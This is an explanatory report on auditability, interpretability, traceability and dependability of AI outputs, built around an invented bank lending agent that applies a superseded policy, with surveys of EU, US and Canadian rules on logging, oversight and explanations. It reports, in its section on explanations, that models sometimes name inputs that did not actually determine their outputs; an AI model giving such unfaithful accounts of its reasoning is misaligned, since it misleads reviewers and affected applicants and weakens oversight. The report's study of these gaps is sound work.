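# Auditability, interpretability, traceability and dependability as separate requirements for AI outputs

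## Four requirements and why an explanation alone does not meet them

An organisation may have to demonstrate four properties of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output, whether a text, score, label, decision or action: auditability, interpretability, traceability and dependability. An output is auditable if someone independent can establish from evidence whether it was appropriate. It is interpretable if a person can understand what it means and how the system reached it well enough to review it. It is traceable if it can be linked to the sources, data, versions, settings and people that produced it. A system is dependable if people can justifiably trust its service, which for outputs chiefly means that the same case gets the same answer on repeated runs.

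*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a design for AI output that keeps its evidence visible, distinguishes users by the questions they need answered. A public agency or regulated firm wants to know whether it can defend a decision afterward. Auditors want to know whether they can reconstruct what the system did without special access to the vendor. An analyst must decide whether to rely on a claim, challenge it or escalate it, and a private individual wants to check what an answer is based on and get the same result next time. An explanation, meaning an account of why the system produced an output, helps with some of these needs, but on its own it can meet at most one of the four requirements, interpretability.

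### How language models and agents produce outputs

Many of the systems in question run on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token it knows. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Sampling means that the software picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature governs how much chance enters. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

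*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a model has only two possible continuations, "refuse" with a score of 2 and "refer" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, it picks "refuse" about 73% of the time, and at 0.5, about 88%. The share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, and at exactly zero, software always picks the top token. Answers can still vary at this setting. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, put the same questions to a model five times at temperature zero, and some of the answers changed.

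An organisation that uses an AI system (the deployer) often accesses the model over the internet, while the model runs on the computers of the company that supplies it (the provider). This is called a hosted model, and the deployer cannot prevent changes to it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a warning that providers update hosted models without notice, so the version a firm validated may not be the one now running.

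An agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools. To call a tool, the model writes a request, such as a search of a document store, in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes this pattern as alternating reasoning and actions, where each tool result can influence later steps. A small difference early in a run can therefore change the rest of the run. The agent's path is the ordered sequence of tool calls, with their inputs and results.

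A run's configuration is everything that stays fixed during the run. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) lists what an agent's behaviour depends on: the source code, model version, instructions, retrieval settings, tool definitions, runtime settings and environment. Most of these can change while the code stays the same, so a record of the software release alone is not enough to identify what produced an output.

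### An invented loan refusal

In an invented example, a bank uses an agent to handle small-business loan applications. One applicant has a yearly cash flow of 118,000 and would owe 100,000 a year in debt service (interest and repayments). Its cover ratio, which is cash flow divided by debt service, is 1.18. The agent calls one tool to fetch the figures and another to search the bank's lending policy. It then refuses the loan and explains that the policy requires refusal when the cover ratio is below 1.25.

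The search had returned version 6 of the policy, which contains that rule, but version 7 was in force. Under version 7, the bank refuses applications below 1.10, refers those from 1.10 to below 1.25 to an underwriter (an employee who assesses credit risk), and approves those at 1.25 or above. At 1.18, the application should have gone to an underwriter. The arithmetic is right, and the explanation matches the rule the agent applied.

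### Where the four ideas come from

Dependability comes from fault-tolerant computing, the branch of engineering that builds systems to keep working when parts of them fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) traces the vocabulary to a joint committee that two professional bodies formed in 1980. The original definition of dependability is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably ...". A second definition adds a criterion, that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Dependability includes availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Reliability in this older sense means continuity of *correct* service, so a system that consistently repeats the same wrong answer is not reliable.

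Repeatability is a narrower property of AI outputs that is worth treating separately, because anyone can measure it without knowing the right answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls it consistency, meaning that the same task leads to the same outcome by a similar route, and lists it apart from robustness, predictability and safety. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also separates several dimensions of reliability, which it takes from safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes agreement between runs from repeated success at the task. If the bank's agent wrongly refuses the loan ten times out of ten, its runs agree perfectly even though it fails the task every time.

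Traceability began in logistics, where it meant the ability to follow goods through their production (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, 2022). The computer scientist Joshua Kroll defined it broadly for computing in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), where it requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) focuses more on individual outputs and defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

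Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, derived the related idea of reviewability from English administrative law, under which courts examine how a public body reached its decision and mostly do not judge the decision's merits. That law requires a decision-maker to consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can check this from records of what went into the decision, without understanding how the model works, and could easily spot the use of a superseded lending policy. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the approach of keeping records from the commissioning of a system through to its investigation, but do not propose holding private firms to public-law standards. They also warn against recording everything, since a mass of badly chosen information can hide what matters.

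The concept of auditability comes from the auditing of accounts and management. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable", which means that an organisation has to arrange its affairs so that they can be checked. The paper defines auditability as the capacity for systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), an audit means that two auditors reach the same conclusion. For the loan, the standard is version 7 of the policy, and two competent auditors with access to it and to the accounts would agree.

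Interpretability is a term from machine learning. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined it in 2017 as the ability to explain or present a system's behaviour in terms people can understand, and their definition is widely used. In 2018 Zachary Lipton divided the transparency of a model into simulatability (a person could work through the whole model), decomposability (each part makes sense separately) and algorithmic transparency (a person understands the learning procedure). Williams and colleagues note that linear models, in which the result changes at a constant rate as an input changes, do well by such measures. Large language models do badly, so the hope of interpreting their outputs rests largely on visible steps, such as a stated rule and a recorded path, and on methods that probe the model from outside or within.

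These terms are not used consistently. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) presented Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability, and corrects this in a footnote added after publication. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, compared seven laws, standards and guidelines and found no two whose concepts of transparency were completely compatible. They also note that writers often use "explainability" and "traceability" interchangeably, and several of the European texts treat both as part of transparency. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), "auditability" means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, and much of this is traceability as defined here. Anyone who has to meet a clause in a contract or a standard should therefore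 check what evidence the clause requires before relying on the term it uses.

### Each requirement can fail while the other three hold

To show that none of the four requirements follows from the others, we need a case for each requirement where it fails and the other three hold.

In one version of the loan case, all four requirements hold and the output is still wrong. The bank has logged the agent's path, including the policy version, and has kept a dated register of its policies that an outside reviewer can consult. The reviewer can follow the comparison of 1.18 with 1.25, and repeated runs all end in refusal. The reviewer finds that the refusal was inappropriate. Auditability makes that finding possible but does not guarantee a good output. Azarang makes a related distinction for software releases. Provenance concerns where a thing came from, traceability concerns how things relate, and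 justifiability concerns whether the evidence warranted the step. Of these, only the question of justifiability can be answered "no".

In the next case, only interpretability is missing. A model trained on the bank's old decisions takes in the figures and returns only the word "refused", with no reasons or visible rule. The log identifies the figures, the training data, the model version and the settings, and every run gives the same result. An outside reviewer can establish that the refusal was wrong by dividing 118,000 by 100,000 and consulting version 7. But the loan officer cannot follow how the system got from the figures to the refusal.

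Traceability fails if the comparison is visible again but the log omits which document the search returned. The reviewer can still check the refusal against version 7 and reject it, and repeated runs still give the same result. But although the bank knows it made a mistake, it cannot tell whether the figure of 1.25 came from version 6, an old leaflet or something the model learned in training, so it does not know what to repair.

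Dependability can fail because the agent writes its own search query, and sampling makes the wording vary. Out of ten runs on the same application, six retrieve version 6 and end in refusal, and four retrieve version 7 and end in referral. The bank has all ten paths on record, each is easy to follow, and a reviewer can judge each output against the policy in force, but the applicant's outcome still depends on chance.

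Auditability, the last requirement, can fail even when the other three are met. In this case the log is complete, the steps are clear and every run ends in refusal, but the bank has overwritten its policy register, so nobody can show which version of the policy applied on the day of the decision. The reviewer knows that the refusal was based on version 6, understands how the system reached it and can reproduce it, but cannot tell whether it was correct. The result is much the same if the bank keeps the register but doesn't let outsiders see it.

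The properties are independent as defined here, but broader definitions would make them less so. Verma and colleagues count the traceability of data and decisions as part of auditability, so they would already treat the incomplete log in the traceability case as a failure of auditability. Steady refusals under the wrong policy would count against dependability by the standard of Avizienis and colleagues. The broader usage is reasonable because the properties support one another in practice, as when a full log lets an auditor work faster and say more. The narrow definitions suit someone who has to find out which piece of evidence is missing. How often real systems have one property without another is an empirical question, but it certainly happens. The eight set-ups of one model that Yorke compared sometimes all gave the same label when human coders had chosen a different one.

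### What an explanation contributes and what it leaves unproved

The agent explains that the bank refuses because cover is 1.18 and the policy requires refusal below 1.25. A reader can confirm from the text alone that the conclusion follows from the premises. The explanation is useful because it provides two claims that someone can check and the applicant can dispute. Williams and colleagues quote an English judge on the benefits of giving reasons, one of which is that they may "alert the recipient to a justiciable flaw in the process", meaning a flaw on which a court could rule. An applicant who reads "below 1.25" can ask for the current policy and discover version 7.

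The text does not establish that either premise is true. The ratio has to be checked against the accounts, and the threshold against the document in force on the relevant date. A citation would not be enough, because the agent could quote version 6 word for word even though it was out of date. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) reports the same gap in automated job interviews. The system checked mechanically that each quoted passage occurred in the candidate's answer, but Alsayed stresses that a match did not show that the passage justified the assessment.

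The explanation also does not show that these premises influenced the system's output. If the model had responded to the applicant's postcode and then written a sentence about cover, that sentence would read the same. An explanation is faithful only if it reflects what produced the output, and a reader cannot tell a faithful explanation from one that merely sounds right by reading it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that when models classified financial material and named the inputs that had counted, other inputs had determined the result.

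*Follow the Norm* (2026) nevertheless defends using such rationales in audits. It argues that people hold someone to account by judging the reasons that person gives, since they cannot observe inner processes, and that even a rationale composed afterwards reveals which norms a model puts first. This seems right if the question is which reasons the bank will stand behind, but it does not help a regulator who needs to know whether the postcode affected the decision. So even for interpretability, an explanation is enough only if it is faithful, and establishing that requires a test independent of the explanation.

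An explanation also covers only one run. In the case where six runs out of ten end in refusal and four in referral, each refusal could come with a clear and faithful explanation, but none of these explanations would mention the referrals. The bank has to repeat the run to find out about them.

The largest omission may lie outside the model. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems with a decision often originate in the purposes for which people use a system, in their assumptions and in the organisation around it. At the bank, somebody approved version 7, but nobody withdrew version 6 from the library that the agent searches. No account of the model's reasoning would reveal that. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanation from reviewability because whoever gives an explanation chooses what goes into it, while reviewability lets the person asking seek out the information they need. Kroll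 (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, went further and urged policymakers to stop seeking an explanation for each behaviour of a system and instead to have its assumptions, choices and judgements of adequacy recorded. That goes too far for the applicant, who has only the one refusal and needs to know the reason for it to contest it. It is sound advice for the bank, because a dated note of who approved version 7, and of when the library was to stop serving version 6, would have exposed the fault faster than any account of the model's reasoning.

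## Find out what European law requires

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), published voluntary ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines put traceability and explainability under transparency, auditability under accountability, and reproducibility under technical robustness. A system is reproducible if it behaves the same way when someone repeats a run under the same conditions. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, made much of this binding. It explicitly requires traceability and addresses auditability indirectly, through duties to document and to cooperate with authorities, but has no article on reproducibility.

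Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use falls in an area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education or credit, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, words the credit entry as systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons". A natural person is a human being, not a company, so the entry would not cover the bank's agent in the invented loan if the bank intended it only for limited companies, but it does if the agent also assesses sole traders, who borrow in their own names. This report assumes that the applicant is a sole trader.

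*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the wording of Articles 12 to 15, 18, 19, 26 and 86 unchanged but changed when the high-risk duties apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems (those in Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The bank therefore has about a year before the duties can bind it.

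### The duties and the evidence they demand

| Article | Who must act | Requirement it mainly serves | Evidence it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Traceability | A system that can log events automatically over its lifetime | Which details to log for a credit decision |
| 13, information for deployers | Provider | Interpretability | Instructions covering purpose, tested accuracy, known limits, and how to read outputs and logs | The reasons for a single output |
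| 14, human oversight | Provider | Interpretability | Measures that let a person understand, override and stop the system | Whether anyone reviews a given output |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Provider | Dependability | Declared accuracy levels and metrics, and measures against errors and faults | Whether repeated runs agree |
| 18, documentation | Provider | Auditability | Technical and quality-management documents, for ten years after the system goes on the market | Evidence about individual outputs |
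| 19, logs | Provider | Traceability | Logs under the provider's control, for at least six months | Logs that someone else controls |
| 26, use of the system | Deployer | Traceability | Logs under the deployer's control, for at least six months, besides monitoring and trained overseers | Logs that someone else controls |
| 86, explanation | Deployer | Interpretability | A clear and meaningful explanation to the affected person | Whether the explanation is faithful and the decision right |

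Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires logging that provides a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The logs have three uses: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation while a deployer uses it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German association of electrical engineers, describes the aim more broadly as traceability, transparency and accountability over the whole life cycle. But all three uses in Article 12 concern how the system behaves in general, and none is to reconstruct one person's case.

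AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, points out that the Act also leaves the contents of the log open. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must record at least when each use started and ended, the reference database the system checked, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A similar list for credit would probably have included the policy library, and with it the version of the policy, which would have exposed the fault in the loan case. Under the text of Article 12, the bank could argue that a log of times, figures and outcomes is enough, but an authority could equally argue that nobody can monitor a lending agent without knowing which policy it applied.

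The retention periods create a further gap. The provider has to keep its technical documentation for ten years, but provider and deployer may delete logs after six months if that suits the system's purpose and no other law requires more. A lender that kept to the minimum could delete the log of a 10 January refusal on 10 July. Someone who complained in August would find full documentation of the system's design but no log of the refusal. The ten years run from the day the system went on the market, so after a refusal in the ninth year, the provider has to keep the documents for only about one more year. Banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, so the periods in that law are likely to matter more to them than the six months.

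Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that Article 50's disclosure duties have been in force since 2 August 2026. They do not fill these gaps, because a mark showing that a machine made a text does not identify the text's sources or the version of the system that produced it.

The Act relies mainly on documents for auditability. The provider must describe the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, its general logic, its main design choices, the origin of its training data and any changes planned in advance. On a reasoned request, the provider must also give an authority whatever is needed to show that the system conforms to the Act, along with access to the logs the provider controls. An outsider can then check the system against the Act. A conforming system can still get a case wrong, so this check doesn't establish whether the bank's policy justified a particular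 refusal.

No independent body has to examine a credit system before it goes into use. According to the amending regulation, biometrics is the only area in Annex III where outside assessment bodies are currently involved. The applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but the Act gives them no right to see the logs.

Articles 13 and 14 support interpretability, mostly for the deployer's staff. The provider must make the system transparent enough for them to interpret its output, a standard that would count against a model that returned only the word "refused". The provider must also describe any features that help explain outputs, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such features may have little to describe. Article 14 requires the system's design to let overseers interpret, disregard or reverse an output,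 and to help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. This lets the bank's staff catch the wrong refusal but does not oblige them to look at it. The Act requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, where it generally requires two people to do so.

### No article requires the same answer twice

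Article 15 comes closest to requiring repeatability. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Because the duty covers consistency only "in those respects", a system satisfies it if its accuracy stays at the declared level, even if its individual answers keep changing.

A small calculation shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 applications and has a 95% chance of deciding each one correctly, independently on every run. Its expected accuracy is 95% each time. The chance that one applicant gets a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the other is

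2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

so on average 95 of the 1,000 applicants would see the correctness of their result change on a second run. Another agent might decide the same 950 cases correctly every time and the same 50 wrongly. Its accuracy is identical, and no result changes. An accuracy figure in the instructions for use would not reveal which of the two agents a bank had bought.

The Act can arguably be read more strictly. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for a law. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74*, high-risk systems should "perform consistently throughout their lifecycle" *and* meet an appropriate level of accuracy, so consistency looks like a separate goal. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible against inconsistencies that may occur within them. An authority could use both passages against an agent that refused the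 same loan in six runs out of ten. But recitals guide interpretation without creating duties, and Article 15 doesn't set a number of runs or a rate of agreement. A deployer who needs repeatable answers should write that into the contract and measure it.

### Two draft standards for logging

Standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 omits. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project, covers event logging in AI systems in general. It describes common logging capabilities and an information model, meaning a shared structure for log entries. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and is meant to support Articles 12, 13 and 14. A provider would use the European standard to find out what the Act requires of a log, and the international one to help design it.

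If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which is one written at the Commission's request, its system is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, but only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The letters "pr" mark 18229-1 as a draft, so following it creates no such presumption. An international standard does not create one either unless the European bodies adopt it and the EU lists it. Both texts are still useful as design guides, and a provider can compare its log against them before the duties begin. A contract that cites either one should name the edition, because a draft can change before publication.

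### The new dates and the argument over the delay

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for systems in products, so the postponement is 16 months for the bank's agent and 12 for a medical device. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses and warns against treating the change as a general pause.

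In its recitals, the European Union justifies the delay on the grounds that standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, also names technical standards as a reason for the delay. A provider that must declare an "appropriate" level of accuracy, with no agreed way to measure it, might build one set of tests now and another when the standard appears.

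AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticised the political deal behind the amendment for weakening key protections. The industry associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE complained that it did not simplify enough.

The shortage of standards seems a good reason to postpone Article 15 but a weaker reason to postpone the keeping of logs, since a lender can store the version number of its lending policy without a European standard. Until the duties apply, people assessed by high-risk systems also go without the new protections. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed that the duties should begin only after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected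 that mechanism, and the law sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the standards may still be missing in December 2027.

The amended Article 111 prolongs the weaker protection for systems already in service. A system in service before 2 December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the bank's agent is in service before the 2027 date and its design stays the same, the exemption could last for years. As worded, the exemption covers the operators of such systems under the whole Act, so it would also remove the applicant's right under Article 86. The amendment does not settle whether a provider's switch to a new hosted model counts as a significant change. To rely on the exemption, the bank would have to show what had changed and when, so it would need the same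 version records that a careful reading of Article 12 would have required.

Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The most natural reading is that nobody can use the right against the bank before 2 December 2027.

### The right to an explanation in data-protection law

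Until then, the applicant can turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted those words on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached that result, and the dispute over its answer went to court.

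The Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law may not impose a blanket rule that denies access whenever it would reveal trade secrets.

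In the loan case, the bank could tell the applicant that the agent would not have refused the loan if yearly cash flow had been 125,000, which would have raised the cover ratio to 1.25. This explanation is short, intelligible and true of the rule the agent applied, so it may well satisfy the Court's test. But the applicant would be left believing that the business is 7,000 short, when under version 7 of the policy the application would have gone to an underwriter without any increase in cash flow.

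Article 86 adds to this right mainly where people take part in the decision. The GDPR provision mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not apply to a bank whose underwriter actually makes the decision, with the agent's advice. Article 86 covers any significant decision that the deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Where other EU law already provides the same right, that law applies instead.

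### Who owes the explanation and who holds the evidence

In the Austrian case, the customer brought her claim against the agency that had scored her. Article 86 places the duty on the organisation that takes the decision, even if it does not know how the system reached its output.

Suppose the bank bought its lending agent as a finished product that runs on the provider's computers. The bank holds the applicant's accounts, the policy library and the register of policy versions, but the record of the agent's steps, including the search that returned version 6, may exist only at the provider. The bank must keep only the logs under its control. The provider must keep its own logs and give an authority access to them on request, but no article obliges it to send the bank the log of one refusal. The instructions for use must describe, "where relevant", how deployers can collect and store logs.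 If the bank did not arrange in advance to collect them, it can repeat the agent's sentence about the 1.25 threshold to the applicant but cannot find out where the threshold came from.

In this role, the bank must also assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, including who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and how applicants can complain, and report the results to the authority. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system on them and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene. Following the governance rules of financial services law counts as fulfilling its duty to monitor the agent. The bank must also ensure that input data under its control is relevant to the system's purpose and "sufficiently representative". A superseded policy in the bank's own library arguably breaches the relevance requirement,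 although the word "representative" suggests that the legislators were thinking more of applicants' data than of internal rules.

The position changes if the bank built the agent itself on a general-purpose hosted model. Under Article 25, anyone who turns a system that was not high-risk into a high-risk one becomes its provider, so the bank takes on the provider's duties in addition to its own. It also has a stronger claim to evidence, because the company that supplied the original system must provide technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The supplier can easily avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms that clearly says nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. Any company that supplies a model or tool for the bank's system must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply.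 The 2026 amendment made breaches of either duty punishable by fines.

A bank that only deploys a finished product has no comparable right to a written agreement, so it has to negotiate for the same evidence. For an agent that runs on a hosted model, the bank should ask for the exact model version that produced each output, a record of the steps the agent took, notice before any update, and copies of the provider's logs for as long as financial services law requires the bank to keep its own.

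## Find out what sector regulators and voluntary frameworks require

Bank supervisors had guidance on models long before the EU drafted the AI Act. In the United States, the main text from 2011 until April 2026 was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covered model risk, the harm a bank can suffer because a model is wrong or because staff misuse a sound one. The typical model was a statistical formula that estimated, for example, the chance that a borrower would default.

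SR 11-7 called for banks to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its workings, assumptions and limits. It also called for validation, which meant checking the model's design, monitoring its performance and comparing its estimates with actual outcomes. Its best-known principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by competent people who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed.

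*Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, shows that the 2011 guidance set specific requirements. At least once a year, banks had to review each model, and the board or its delegates had to review the bank's policies on models. A bank that bought a model had to obtain evidence of its development from the vendor and plan for disruptions at the vendor. These requirements supported the auditability of the model, but the guidance did not require a bank to show why a particular applicant got a particular answer.

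### The 2026 revision leaves language models out

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps validation and effective challenge but describes them as sound practice, leaves the details to each bank and sets no interval for validation. On documentation, it says only that adequate records support risk management, for example by helping a bank to continue operating and to track recommendations. It no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with the model, a reference that gave the 2011 text something close to a test of auditability.

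The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although under a footnote the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Under that wording, a bank that ignored the guidance and also harmed borrowers could hardly claim protection from criticism.

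SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If the bank in the loan case were American, the guidance would not cover its agent, nor would it cover an employee dividing 118,000 by 100,000 in a spreadsheet. It would cover a conventional statistical score that estimates the same applicant's chance of default. The bank could therefore validate the score thoroughly and apply none of the guidance to the agent that makes the decision, although the footnote that excludes agents leaves the bank's general risk management responsible for them.

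### Separate guidance followed in November

When the agencies published the revision, they also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). By June, without waiting for new guidance, examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of the state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

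The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's own examiners issued on 4 November, is the closest thing to federal guidance on agents. "Super intelligence" is a recent executive order's term for AI and does not imply abilities beyond human ones. One of the framework's sixteen components is "Documentation & Auditability". OCC examiners may use the framework to judge a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

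Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists suggestions that apply to the loan case. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document which data and systems an agent is allowed to access. It may adapt validation to a system that gives varying answers or runs on a continuously updated model. Its monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank that followed the first suggestion would have had to list its policy library, and someone might then have asked why version 6 was still there.

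The framework's suggestions are optional and create no enforceable standards. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Banks can best use it to anticipate examiners' questions.

### US lenders must still give the real reasons for a refusal

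The binding duties come from laws that apply whatever technology a bank uses. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a guide for internal auditors, cites the information security standards of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for customer data, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, for credit decisions. It also notes that buying a system from a vendor still creates a third-party relationship under guidance the agencies issued in 2023.

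Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, even if it used a complex model. A reason from a standard list is not enough if it doesn't reflect the actual basis for the refusal. The rule also covers business credit. If the applicant's yearly revenue is $1 million or less, the lender may either state its reasons or tell the applicant it has the right to ask for them.

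Regulation B is stricter than Article 86 of the AI Act in one respect, because it requires the stated reason to match what actually drove the decision. In the loan case, a notice that cash flow was too low for the proposed debt would be specific and would accurately describe the rule the agent applied. If the agent had instead responded to the applicant's postcode, the same notice would break the law, so the bank needs evidence beyond the agent's own explanation. However, Regulation B does not require the bank to have applied the right version of its policy, so an accurate notice based on version 6 would satisfy the duty to give reasons.

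Regulatory Council suggests sampling refusals in which AI played a part, trying to reconstruct what drove each one, and comparing the result with the reasons the bank gave. If the reconstruction depends on a vendor's system and the contract gives the bank no access to the relevant data, the auditor has found a problem even before reviewing the explanations. Regulation B also requires the bank to keep the recorded information it used to evaluate an application, generally for 25 months for consumer credit and 12 months for small-business credit. Both periods are longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

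There is now less official guidance on interpreting the rules. In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, withdrew 67 interpretive rules, policy statements and advisory opinions but left the regulation itself unchanged. Regulatory Council concludes that a bank should write down its own interpretation of the rule, the frameworks it believes apply to each system, and the name of a responsible person.

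### Canada includes the systems that the US guidance excludes

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, chose a wider scope. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, defines a model as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI and machine learning, that processes data to generate results. Commenters asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI said it had kept it broad on purpose. According to a summary on Mondaq, the version now in force covers only deposit-taking institutions. The new version covers all federally regulated financial institutions and prohibits no particular modelling approach.

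Under E-23, the intensity of controls depends on a model's risk rating. People independent of the developers review the model's design and performance, and again after a modification or a significant change in data. Data used in development should be traceable, with documented provenance (where it came from) and lineage (what happened to it on the way). The institution keeps an inventory entry for every model with more than negligible risk, listing its version, deployment date, reviewer, approver, dependencies, data sources and approved uses.

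A Canadian bank would have to include its lending agent in this process, and the inventory entry could well name the policy library as a data source. But the required fields include the version of the model and not the version of each source, so an entry that read "lending policy library" would be complete even while the library was serving version 6. The inventory also describes models, so it cannot replace a log of individual decisions.

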